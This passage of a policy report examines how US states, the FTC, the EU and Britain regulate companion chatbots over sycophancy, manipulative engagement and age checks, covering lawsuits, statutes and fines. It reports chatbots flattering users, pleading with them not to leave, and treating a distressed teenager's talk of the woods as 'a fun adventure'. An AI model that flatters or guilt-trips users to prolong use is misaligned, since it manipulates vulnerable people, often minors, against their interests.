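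Some of Florida's evidence is weak. It cites the MIT study of heavy users, which can't show that ChatGPT made them lonely. It also cites an exchange in which a researcher posing as a teenage girl said she was hearing voices and thinking of going into the woods, and a chatbot replied that a trip together sounded like "a fun adventure". Florida does not say that this chatbot was ChatGPT. OpenAI's own records may provide better evidence. For example, they may show what staff knew about return visits when they released the flattering update of April 2025. States can demand such records in discovery, as families can.

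OpenAI could argue that it hid nothing, since it published a long explanation of that update and its public rules for ChatGPT discourage sycophancy. But few parents read AI companies' technical posts. A state usually doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, which makes it easier to sue over a fault that training can produce unintentionally. Intent or knowledge may matter more for penalties, which in Oregon require a wilful violation.

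OpenAI's public reply has been brief. After the October suits, it said it had built safety protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). It gave nearly the same answer to Oregon, pointing to parental controls, break reminders and protections suited to a user's age. That answer doesn't address Oregon's allegation that the protections often fail.

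Montana has a more direct way to challenge engagement optimization. Its privacy law forbids companies from using a design feature to "significantly increase, sustain, or extend" a minor's use of an online service unless they get consent. Montana can challenge a feature under this rule even if the company described it honestly. But the rule protects only minors, and a company can comply by getting consent from the teenager or, for a younger child, from a parent.

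### What a violation costs

Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The total could be very small or very large, depending on what the court counts as one violation. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands under 13. The violation counts in this table are invented but consistent with that allegation.

| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
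|---|---|---|
| Each misleading advertising campaign | 10 | $100,000 |
| Each user under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each user in Florida | 2 million | $20 billion |

A judge can impose less than the maximum, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. Even so, penalties could make up for the damages companies avoid because many injured people never sue. In the earlier example, making a chatbot less flattering cost a company $20 million a year but saved it only $5 million in damages. If the company also expected to pay a $10,000 penalty for each of 1,500 misled users a year, avoiding those penalties would save another $15 million, and the change would break even.

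Oregon's suit seeks at least $2.035 billion. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) describes this as damages to compensate Oregonians. Megaw (2026), in *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work*, links it to financial harm suffered by the state itself and says Oregon also wants civil penalties. The figure is not a number of violations multiplied by a rate, and neither report explains how the state arrived at it.

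Oregon says that ChatGPT has hundreds of thousands of users in the state. If there are 500,000, the claim comes to $4,070 per user, or about 17 years of ChatGPT Plus subscriptions. Refunds could not plausibly add up to that much, so the state is presumably counting wider costs, such as medical care or public services. Oregon law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per wilful violation, so the claim equals the maximum penalty for 81,400 violations.

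Because Oregon is asking for damages, it will have to show how much harm ChatGPT caused and to whom, which a state usually does not have to prove in a consumer-protection suit. Attorney General Dan Rayfield told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit. The state may therefore find it much easier to win penalties and a court order than $2 billion in damages.

### The Federal Trade Commission

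The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national law against unfair and deceptive practices, began with a study. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they test for harm and what they tell parents. The FTC can demand such information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry is not known to have led to any findings or lawsuits so far. Such studies can take years. The FTC began a similar one on social media and video streaming in December 2020 and reported in September 2024.

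The FTC has since moved closer to enforcement. On 14 October 2026, the day the eight states sued, it reportedly sent investigative demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Zweifel-Keegan, who cites Axios. They could lead to a deception case, but the reported subjects suggest the FTC is at least as interested in cybersecurity as in companionship and flattery.

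### Changing the advertisements or the chatbot

A company can often answer a deception claim by changing what it tells customers. OpenAI could stop describing ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and warn users that it may flatter them. These changes might help parents decide whether to allow ChatGPT, but a warning would be less useful to adults who can't tell when a chatbot is flattering them. Companies might also promise less, which would leave testers and states with fewer claims to check.

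The states are asking for changes beyond advertising. Oregon wants stronger age checks, protection against harmful interactions, working alerts, and clearer information about emotional dependence. A judge can easily tell whether a company has introduced age checks, but would struggle to write an order that made a chatbot less flattering without making it cold or useless. A judge could instead require regular independent tests for sycophancy, with published results.

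Ten states have sued OpenAI in their own courts over harm to ChatGPT's users, and no decision had been reported by early December 2026. One court might find ChatGPT's humanlike manner unfair while another finds it lawful. OpenAI could then offer different versions in different states or apply the strictest order everywhere. Applying the strictest order would be simpler, but it would let one state's judge decide how ChatGPT behaves for the whole country.

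OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company wants policies "that apply to the entire AI industry and not just one company". The argument is self-serving, but it has some merit, because if a court makes only ChatGPT less flattering, users who dislike the change can move to a rival that no state has sued.

The prospect of being sued next may restrain those rivals. Bloomberg Government's May legal analysis, *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), reported that some companies had begun to change their policies and practices to prepare for investigations. They have more reason to do so since Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes that settlement as the background to the October suits. But a company preparing for an investigation may start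 with its advertisements and record-keeping, which cost less to change than a chatbot that users like.

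## Laws written for companion chatbots

A statute can set rules for chatbots in advance, whereas under general consumer law a company may learn that its chatbot's behaviour is illegal only when a court rules on it. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that twelve American states had passed by September 2026. These laws impose three kinds of duty. Disclosure duties make a company tell users something, usually that the chatbot is not human. Crisis duties make it respond when a user mentions suicide or self-harm. Design limits restrict the features that keep people talking.

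All twelve laws impose disclosure and crisis duties. Ten also include protections for minors, generally with some limit on manipulation. Nine of the twelve, however, do not take effect until 2027. The table shows four of these laws and two that New York and California added in the autumn.

| Law and start date | Disclosure | Crisis response | Design limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's first law, November 2025 | Notice at the start and every three hours | Protocol for suicidal users | None |
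| California's SB 243, January 2026 | Notice if users could be misled; break reminders for known minors | Protocol; yearly count of referrals from July 2027 | For known minors, limits on sexual content only |
| Oregon's SB 1546, January 2027 | Similar to SB 243 | Protocol, with further help if the user stays in distress | For minors, no rewards meant to maximize time and no guilt at goodbye |
| Washington's HB 2225, January 2027 | Notice at the start and every three hours; hourly for minors | Protocol that includes eating disorders | For minors, no "manipulative engagement techniques" |
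| California's Adam's Law, mostly July 2027 | Periodic notices for children | Referral, plus a parental alert or direct access to a crisis line | For children, time limits, memory and notifications off, no excessive flattery |
| New York's second law, January 2027 | No new notice | No new protocol | For minors, no flattery, emotional appeals or simulated relationship |

### Reminders and crisis protocols

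New York's first law requires a company to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Under New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), the notice must appear when a conversation begins and every three hours while it continues. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. The law exempts systems used mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The maker of a general assistant could argue that this exempts its product, even if many people confide in it.

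Penalties under New York's AI companion law reach $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. A company that broke the law every day for a year would owe at most about $5.5 million, or what 23,000 ChatGPT Plus subscribers pay in a year.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any chatbot that can meet "a user's social needs" and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions such as customer service bots. To offer one, a company must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and it must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Because these extra duties apply only when the company knows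 a user is a minor, a company that never asks users' ages has fewer duties than one that does.

An earlier version of the bill would have prohibited reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required regular independent audits, according to a California legislative committee's analysis. An industry coalition opposed the bill, and the final law contains neither provision.

California's law, SB 243, lets injured users sue, while only the attorney general can seek penalties under New York's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* points out. A successful plaintiff under SB 243 gets actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fixed sum could make small harms worth suing over if many users brought a case together. But SB 243 doesn't prohibit flattery, so users can't sue under it for flattery alone.

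### Limits on what keeps users talking

In March 2026, Oregon and Washington went beyond SB 243 by regulating engagement itself (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026) requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from giving minors rewards or affirmations "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" they spend with it. Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) lists eight forbidden techniques, including "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" and statements designed to discourage breaks.

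The Oregon and Washington laws both plainly forbid companion chatbots from answering a minor's goodbye with the needy appeals that De Freitas and colleagues found in popular apps. But the most effective tactic, hinting at something to come, works through curiosity. Oregon's ban on arousing guilt or sympathy probably doesn't cover it, though Washington's rule on breaks might.

Companies can also base a defence on the words "purpose" and "designed", since training can produce flattery unintentionally. That defence would be much weaker if a company had seen in an A/B test that praise raised return visits and released the flattering version anyway.

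California's second law, Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, relies less on intention. A company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for children (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The enacted text also requires reasonable measures against, among other things, "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

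Its strictest limits are default settings. From July 2027, children's accounts must start with push notifications and memory of past conversations switched off, although 16- and 17-year-olds can have memory with certain safeguards. Children can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults, so they protect children whose parents never open the settings. But the daily limit applies to each company separately, so a child could spend two hours on each of three companies' apps.

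Adam's Law also appears to delete SB 243's special rules for minors before their replacements take effect. Unless California corrects this, companies there may have no duty to give known minors break reminders between January and July 2027.

Companies that let children use their chatbots will need an independent audit by 2029 and every two years afterwards. The auditor's full report can stay confidential, but the company must publish a summary. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, would have qualified for this exemption because its annualized revenue peaked at about $64 million.

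New York's second law bans flattery most directly. Governor Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation. For minors and anyone whose age the company has not checked, it prohibits twelve features, including replies that "engage in flattery or sycophancy".

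The law does not define sycophancy or excuse a company that has taken reasonable measures. On a strict reading, all 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann checked might be illegal for minors in New York. Another clause forbids replies framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions", which could stop it from telling a teenager "I think you owe your sister an apology". The attorney general can write more detailed rules, and companies will probably need them.

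The same law bans replies that optimize engagement only when they override the chatbot's safety guardrails, so it does little to restrict a company with few guardrails. But it does address part of the judgment-proof problem by requiring courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they arranged their structure to avoid liability and this would prevent the state from collecting.

Connecticut instead forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, according to Tobey and colleagues. A company may find it easier to exclude minors than to show that its chatbot could never behave that way.

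American laws that limit engagement mainly protect minors. In New York and California, they also cover adults whose age a company has not checked, but adults who verify their age can still get a flattering companion. The laws therefore leave out many of the people most attached to GPT-4o, who were paying adults.

China's internet regulator proposed rules for adults as well. Its December 2025 draft on human-like AI would forbid companies from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and forbid companies from obstructing users who want to leave an emotional companion. Banning a design goal addresses engagement optimization more directly than banning a list of phrases, but officials would need to see a company's internal targets and tests to enforce it. Australia's codes, which began to cover companion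 chatbots in March 2026, mainly aim to keep sexual material and encouragement of self-harm away from children, and do little about flattery.

### Whether reminders help

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York legislator Alex Bores said that people who know they are talking to an AI can still start to treat it as human. He argued that a reminder interrupts that process and so may prevent emotional attachment.

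The experiments on flattery give some reason to doubt that reminding users they are talking to an AI will protect them. Flattery swayed Cheng and colleagues' participants even when they knew it came from an AI, and it did so long before a reminder at the three-hour mark would appear.

These experiments did not test whether repeated reminders reduce attachment over months. People who campaigned to keep GPT-4o already knew it was an AI model, so reminders would probably have changed little for them. A reminder might help more if a user has begun to believe that a character is real, as Megan Garcia alleges her son did.

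Reminders could also backfire. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas and colleagues had people talk to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid of revealing personal things than those who believed a person was. A reminder that no human is listening might therefore encourage some users to confide more, and it might also upset a lonely person in the middle of a difficult conversation. Companies could test for these effects by randomly varying the timing and wording of reminders and following users for several months.

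ChatGPT showed no reminders in Common Sense Media's three-hour sessions, which were spread over several chats. This would not necessarily violate SB 243, because the law requires reminders only in "continuing" interactions and, as Gluck notes, does not define how long a pause must be to end one. A company that restarts the timer with every new chat could show very few reminders.

### Enforcement and results

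No penalty or judgment under New York's first law or SB 243 is publicly known. Oregon, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska sued OpenAI in autumn 2026, but they relied on other laws because their companion statutes had not taken effect.

The newer laws carry larger penalties. Adam's Law allows up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A company that negligently failed to limit 100,000 Californian children's time on its chatbot could owe up to $500 million. Counting by child avoids much of the uncertainty over what constitutes one violation. New York's second law allows $25,000 per violation but does not specify how to count violations.

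Families have a narrower role under Adam's Law, which lets them sue only over actual harm. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, which excludes most effects of everyday flattery. In Washington, injured users can sue for their actual losses, and a court can as much as triple the award, subject to a $25,000 cap, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*.

There is also no good evidence yet that any of these laws has reduced harm, and the reports that SB 243 requires from July 2027 may not provide it. Companies will report how many times they referred users to crisis services. If that number rises, more users may be in distress, the company may have become better at noticing them, or it may be showing the hotline more often. SB 243 forbids companies to include other information, such as the number of users, which readers would need to calculate a rate.

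### Free speech, privacy and lost support

Bans on flattery and simulated emotion are easier to challenge on free-speech grounds than disclosure rules, because the bans restrict what a chatbot expresses. Gluck thinks Oregon's limits may raise First Amendment concerns. If courts treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech, a state will need a strong justification for forbidding excessive praise. Limits on session length and push notifications depend less on what the chatbot writes, so they may be easier to defend. If a court strikes down one provision of Adam's Law, the others can survive, so California could lose its rule on flattery but keep its time limits.

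Age checks create a different problem, because adults may have to prove their age to a company that also holds their private conversations. Some would hesitate, given Character.AI's plan to sell users' chats. New York requires companies to offer several methods, at least one of which must either work without government identification or let users stay anonymous to the company. Companies must delete the data immediately afterwards. In California, phones will pass a user's age bracket to apps, but people who use a chatbot through a web browser may need another check. According to Eichen and Leong, draft rules there allow facial age estimation, identity documents or cryptographic proof, but not simply asking users how old they are.

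Some people also value what these laws restrict. Washington's legislature acknowledged that companions may offer "accessible emotional support", and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) links their popularity to loneliness. Zweifel-Keegan writes that such bills "seek to regulate loneliness". A company facing penalties may make its chatbot cold to avoid a legal dispute over how much praise is excessive.

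A poorly drafted limit can weaken a safeguard. New York's second law bars chatbots from using information about a minor's mental health from an earlier session. OpenAI's safety summaries depend on this kind of information. California's rule on memory exempts information necessary for a child's safety, but New York's law has no such exception.

### Whether Congress will override the states

Critics of state chatbot laws have urged Congress to write one national rule, which companies would find easier to follow than a dozen state laws, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Congress has considered both stricter rules for chatbots and limits on state regulation. The GUARD Act, which senators from both parties introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors and require age checks. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed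 ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to restrain the states with an executive order in December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but specified that the administration's proposal for a national law should leave child-safety protections alone. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the states kept legislating. In late October, Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI. Democrats won both houses in November, but a federal law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

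A national limit on chatbot flattery could help companies with candid chatbots, because their American rivals would have to follow it too. But a national law that required only disclosures and crisis protocols, and overrode stricter state laws, would remove most design limits before anyone could find out whether they work.

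## European enforcement against manipulative chatbots

The European Union has wider powers over manipulative chatbots than US states. EU law restricts how companies use personal data, bans some kinds of manipulation by AI, prohibits unfair commercial practices, and makes the largest online services assess the risks they pose to users' mental health. Authorities have seldom used these powers against companion chatbots. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued the best-known fines for breaches of privacy and age-check rules, not for emotional manipulation.

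### Italy's case against Replika

On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka, the American company that runs Replika, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot can't hold a conversation without processing what the user writes, so the order effectively banned Replika there. The order took effect as soon as Luka received it, and Luka blocked the app and its website in Italy.

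Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against Replika after journalists tested the app and reported risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), Replika asked new users only for their name, email address and gender, and did not block people who said they were minors. Its privacy notice did not explain how Luka, the app's developer, used children's data. Luka also could not rely on a contract with the child to justify using that data, because children can't make such contracts under Italian law.

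The order discussed emotional influence only briefly. Luka advertised Replika as a way to improve users' mood, and the Garante thought that features affecting mood could increase the risks to vulnerable users. But the order listed only violations of data protection law.

In June 2023 the Garante agreed to lift the block if Luka met six conditions. These included an age check at registration, a waiting period so that rejected minors could not simply enter a new date of birth, and a way for users to report inappropriate replies. Luka said in July that it had met all six. It planned to offer Italians a free version and a paid one with romantic but not sexual conversations, and said the payment card would act as an extra age check. Charging for romantic conversations would make it harder for a child to get a romantic companion, but would also tie Luka's Italian revenue to adults' romantic attachment.

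Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) describes large gaps that remained in the age checks in April 2025. A child who had registered with a false date of birth could later change it to the real one and keep using the app. A child rejected by the age check could open a private browser window and register with a made-up email address. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct its age checks and privacy policy. According to Garante Privacy's press release *AI* (2025), it also fined the company €5 million, and an appeal was pending. There is no public report of a ruling on the appeal, or of whether Luka closed the gaps.

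The Garante also learned that Luka refined Replika's language model using users' ratings and short extracts from their conversations. Users could mark replies with reactions such as "like" or "love" and rate a conversation as happy, neutral or sad. Training on such ratings can teach a model to flatter. The Garante opened a separate investigation into the model's training, but it concerns whether Luka had a legal basis for using the data, not whether the training made Replika more manipulative.

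### Character.AI and OpenAI in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation into Character.AI on 7 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, shortly after Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida. It fined the company €158,000 in July 2026. According to the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, the company's failings included an inadequate privacy notice, a late assessment of the risks to users' data, and weaknesses in age checks and the protection of minors.

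The fine was roughly what Character.AI earned in a day at its peak, so it can hardly have affected a company that was losing more than $8 million a month. The Garante also ordered corrective measures, which could matter more if the app's new owner has to follow them.

In November 2024 the Garante imposed a much larger fine, €15 million, on OpenAI over ChatGPT, partly because the company had no system for checking users' ages. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), a civil court in Rome, annulled the fine in March 2026. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm points out in its summary, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026).

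The court objected that the wrong country had imposed the fine. Under EU data protection law, a company that operates across borders deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its main European office. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante had notified the company of its charges. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland, even if the alleged violations had happened earlier.

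Luka might be able to make a similar argument. It told the Garante in 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, but the Garante decided the case itself. EDPB's *AI*, a summary from the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, lists the case as a national one. If a court accepted Luka's claim, it could annul the fine without considering whether children were at risk.

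### A pleading chatbot under the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains two bans relevant to manipulation. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The other covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Either ban applies only if the system distorts someone's behaviour, or is intended to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

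*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets these bans. The guidelines are not binding, and regulators have to assess each system individually, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means.

Suppose a companion chatbot answers an adult's goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" A regulator would do better to call this plea manipulative than subliminal or deceptive. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, and the plea works through guilt without giving the user any reason to stay. It is not subliminal, since the user can read it. It may be deceptive, because it claims a need that the company has no good reason to think the chatbot has, but a user who knows the chatbot is a machine may not be fooled.

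As under the Oregon and Washington laws, the company could reply that training produced the line unintentionally. The word "purposefully" gives this defence some support. But the ban also covers systems that distort behaviour without being meant to, and according to the act's preamble, a regulator does not have to prove intent to cause harm.

The regulator must next show that the plea appreciably impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision, and so led the user to a decision they would not otherwise have made. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a needy reply kept people 26 seconds longer than a neutral one, but people who stay briefly out of politeness may still know that they want to leave.

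Significant harm is even harder to prove. The preamble lets regulators count harm that builds up over time. A user who says goodbye ten times a day and loses 26 seconds each time would lose about 26 hours a year, which is a nuisance but probably not a significant harm. The regulator would need evidence that the pleas caused something worse, such as lost sleep, isolation from friends or deeper depression.

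The ban on exploiting vulnerability may be easier to apply to a child, because it doesn't require a manipulative technique. A 13-year-old is vulnerable because of age, and a user with a serious mental illness may count as disabled. A lonely or recently bereaved adult might not be covered, since the act's examples of a vulnerable social situation are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority. Even for a child, the regulator would have to show that significant harm occurred or was reasonably likely. Everyday flattery probably wouldn't meet that test in most cases.

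The EU AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, and the rules on fines took effect that August. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*. Large companies face whichever figure is higher and small ones whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €700,000, which may be too little to deter one that earns most of its money from users' attachment to its chatbot.

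National authorities do most of the enforcement, while the Commission's AI Office coordinates it at EU level. No authority is publicly known to have punished a chatbot company under Article 5. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the act's other demands on most chatbots as minimal. The main one is to tell people they are talking to an AI.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but leave the two bans on manipulation and exploitation unchanged. It would also have the AI Office supervise chatbots, such as ChatGPT, that run on their maker's own general-purpose model. For companion chatbots, the change of supervisor would probably matter more than the delay.

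### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives the Commission another way to supervise OpenAI. It imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027 OpenAI must begin assessing and reducing the risks ChatGPT poses, including risks to minors and to users' mental well-being.

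OpenAI will also have to pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. If that access extends to real conversations, researchers could check for themselves whether OpenAI's safeguards reduce harm, instead of relying on the company's own figures. They could also study its advertising, because OpenAI must publish a record of the ads it shows.

But these duties may not fully cover ordinary conversation. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, while most people experience ChatGPT mainly as a chatbot. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Even if it does not, they think the law still allows a broad assessment of how the model's design affects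 users.

A companion app with fewer than 45 million EU users has none of these extra duties, even if it pleads with every user who tries to leave. The DSA is therefore best suited to the most popular chatbots, which are not necessarily the most manipulative.

### Consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Existing EU consumer law may suit small companion apps better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to companies of any size and bans aggressive practices that impair people's choices through undue influence. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, those choices include whether to keep using a service. A consumer authority could therefore argue that it is illegal for a chatbot to make users feel guilty for leaving, and the authority would not have to prove significant harm.

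Authorities have paid more attention to chatbots' accuracy than to manipulation. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek over whether it warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could give false answers.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act, which would apply directly in all 27 member states. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the draft forbids online interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The Commission could blacklist particular tricks without a new law, so it could ban needy goodbyes by name if evidence against them grew. It could also fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for violations that affect much of the EU.

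The draft also covers people whose judgment is impaired by a serious misfortune. This might protect a grieving user whom the AI Act's list of vulnerabilities leaves out.

It is less clear that a chatbot's reply counts as part of an online interface. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) describes a law aimed at social media, shops, streaming, booking sites and games. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave for later analysis how well the Act would protect people who use AI agents.

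The Commission wants to let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights objects that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. This objection is especially strong for flattery, because many users don't notice it.

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each person in the EU. The estimate covers online commerce generally, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit would come from better chatbots.

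### Compensation for injured users

EU countries must put a revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, so a European family would avoid one of the main disputes in *Garcia*. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm. A court can presume a defect or its effects if the family shows that they are likely and the technology's complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove.

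The directive's presumption could help plaintiffs prove that a chatbot caused a suicide, though a company can still try to rebut it with evidence that the user was already in danger. The company can also argue that the harm came from information, which the directive does not treat as a product. European courts may therefore have to separate a chatbot's design from its content, as Judge Conway tried to do in Florida. The new rules apply only to products that companies put on the market after the deadline, so they won't help people injured before then.

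### The Netherlands and Britain

The Dutch data protection authority has looked more closely than the Garante at how companion apps hold people's attention. In February 2025 it published a study of nine chatbot apps for friendship and mental health, warning that many contained addictive elements and gave unreliable or harmful answers to people in a crisis. The study came with no fine or order for any app to change.

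Britain is outside the EU and relies partly on its Online Safety Act, which Parliament wrote mainly for services where people share content or search the web. The regulator, Ofcom, said in November 2024 that the act covers chatbots that users make and share, as on Character.AI, and those that search several websites. A private companion chatbot that doesn't search the web could fall outside most of the act's rules.

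In February 2026 the British government said it would close this gap by requiring all chatbots to protect users from illegal content. That would cover a chatbot that encourages suicide, which is a crime in Britain, but not one that flatters its users or begs them to stay.

British consumer law may be more useful against chatbots' pleading and flattery. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for unfair practices without first going to court. The authority is not known to have used this power against a companion chatbot.

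### Why enforcement is slow

The Garante blocked Replika within days of the press reports but took another 26 months to impose a fine. Its investigation of Character.AI took 20 months. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* attributes the failure of existing rules to slow, complicated enforcement, and notes that manipulation is difficult to prove in court.

The Garante concentrated on age checks partly because their failures are easier to prove than psychological harm. An official can show that an age check fails by opening an account with a made-up email address. Proving that a chatbot's pleas made someone depressed would require at least that person's conversations and medical history.

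Responsibility is also divided. A single companion app can raise problems that fall to different bodies:

| Problem | Law | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Children get past the age check | Data protection law | The authority where the company has its main EU office; without one, any national authority |
| A manipulative technique causes significant harm | AI Act | A national authority or the AI Office |
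| The app pressures users into staying | Consumer law | National consumer authorities |
| A very large service endangers users' mental health | Digital Services Act | The Commission |
| A user suffers a psychological injury | Product liability law | A court, if the user or family sues |

A regulator may wait for another to act, or may act and then lose in court because the case belonged to a different regulator. The OpenAI case took more than two years from the Garante's formal charges to the court's judgment, which left open whether ChatGPT's age checks had been adequate. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would reduce this problem by letting the Commission handle some cross-border cases itself.

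Regulators also have limited staff and expertise. Data protection authorities supervise hospitals, banks and employers as well, so they can give companion apps only part of their attention. Many EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline for choosing authorities to enforce the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, the Commission itself thinks that weak enforcement and legal uncertainty undermine consumer protection.

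The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act. Goodwin thought in 2025 that it could enter into force by late 2027. The draft gives companies another 12 months to comply, so its rules might not apply until late 2028. Governments also disagree about how much Europe should regulate while it tries to build its own AI industry, and President Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. Critics quoted by The Brussels Times said that the Commission had chosen to give in to the tech industry.

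### Reasons for caution

Quick enforcement can hurt the people it is meant to protect. The Garante's block on Replika covered every user in Italy because, without age checks, no one could reliably tell children from adults. An adult who relied on a chatbot companion for comfort could suddenly lose it. A regulator could reduce this harm by giving adults notice, or by first ordering the company to stop accepting new users, but either choice would leave some children exposed for longer.

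Stronger age checks can also conflict with privacy. The Garante criticised Replika for asking users to confirm their age only when they explicitly said they were minors. To identify other minors, Luka would have to analyse private conversations for subtler signs of age.

A broad ban on emotional influence could make useful chatbots worse. Goutbeek's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* reports that more than 100 million Europeans use ChatGPT, many of them for emotional support or relationship advice. It finds that the benefits and harms of AI companions depend heavily on design choices. This is a reason to prohibit particular features, such as pleas to stay when a user says goodbye, rather than warmth in general.

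## How fast the response has been, compared with social media

Two or three years is a long wait for a fine, but social media companies went much longer without facing a serious lawsuit over how they design their apps. They are a useful comparison because they also profit from holding people's attention, and the cases against them are further along. In 2026 they lost their first jury trials, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to limit the time teenagers spend on both.

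### The two timelines

The table measures time from the launch of the best-known product of each kind. Each row gives an early and prominent case.

| Milestone | Social media | Years after Facebook's launch | Chatbots | Years after ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | February 2004 | – | November 2022 | – |
| Widely reported suicide linked to a service | November 2007 (MySpace) | 3.8 | March 2023 (Chai) | 0.3 |
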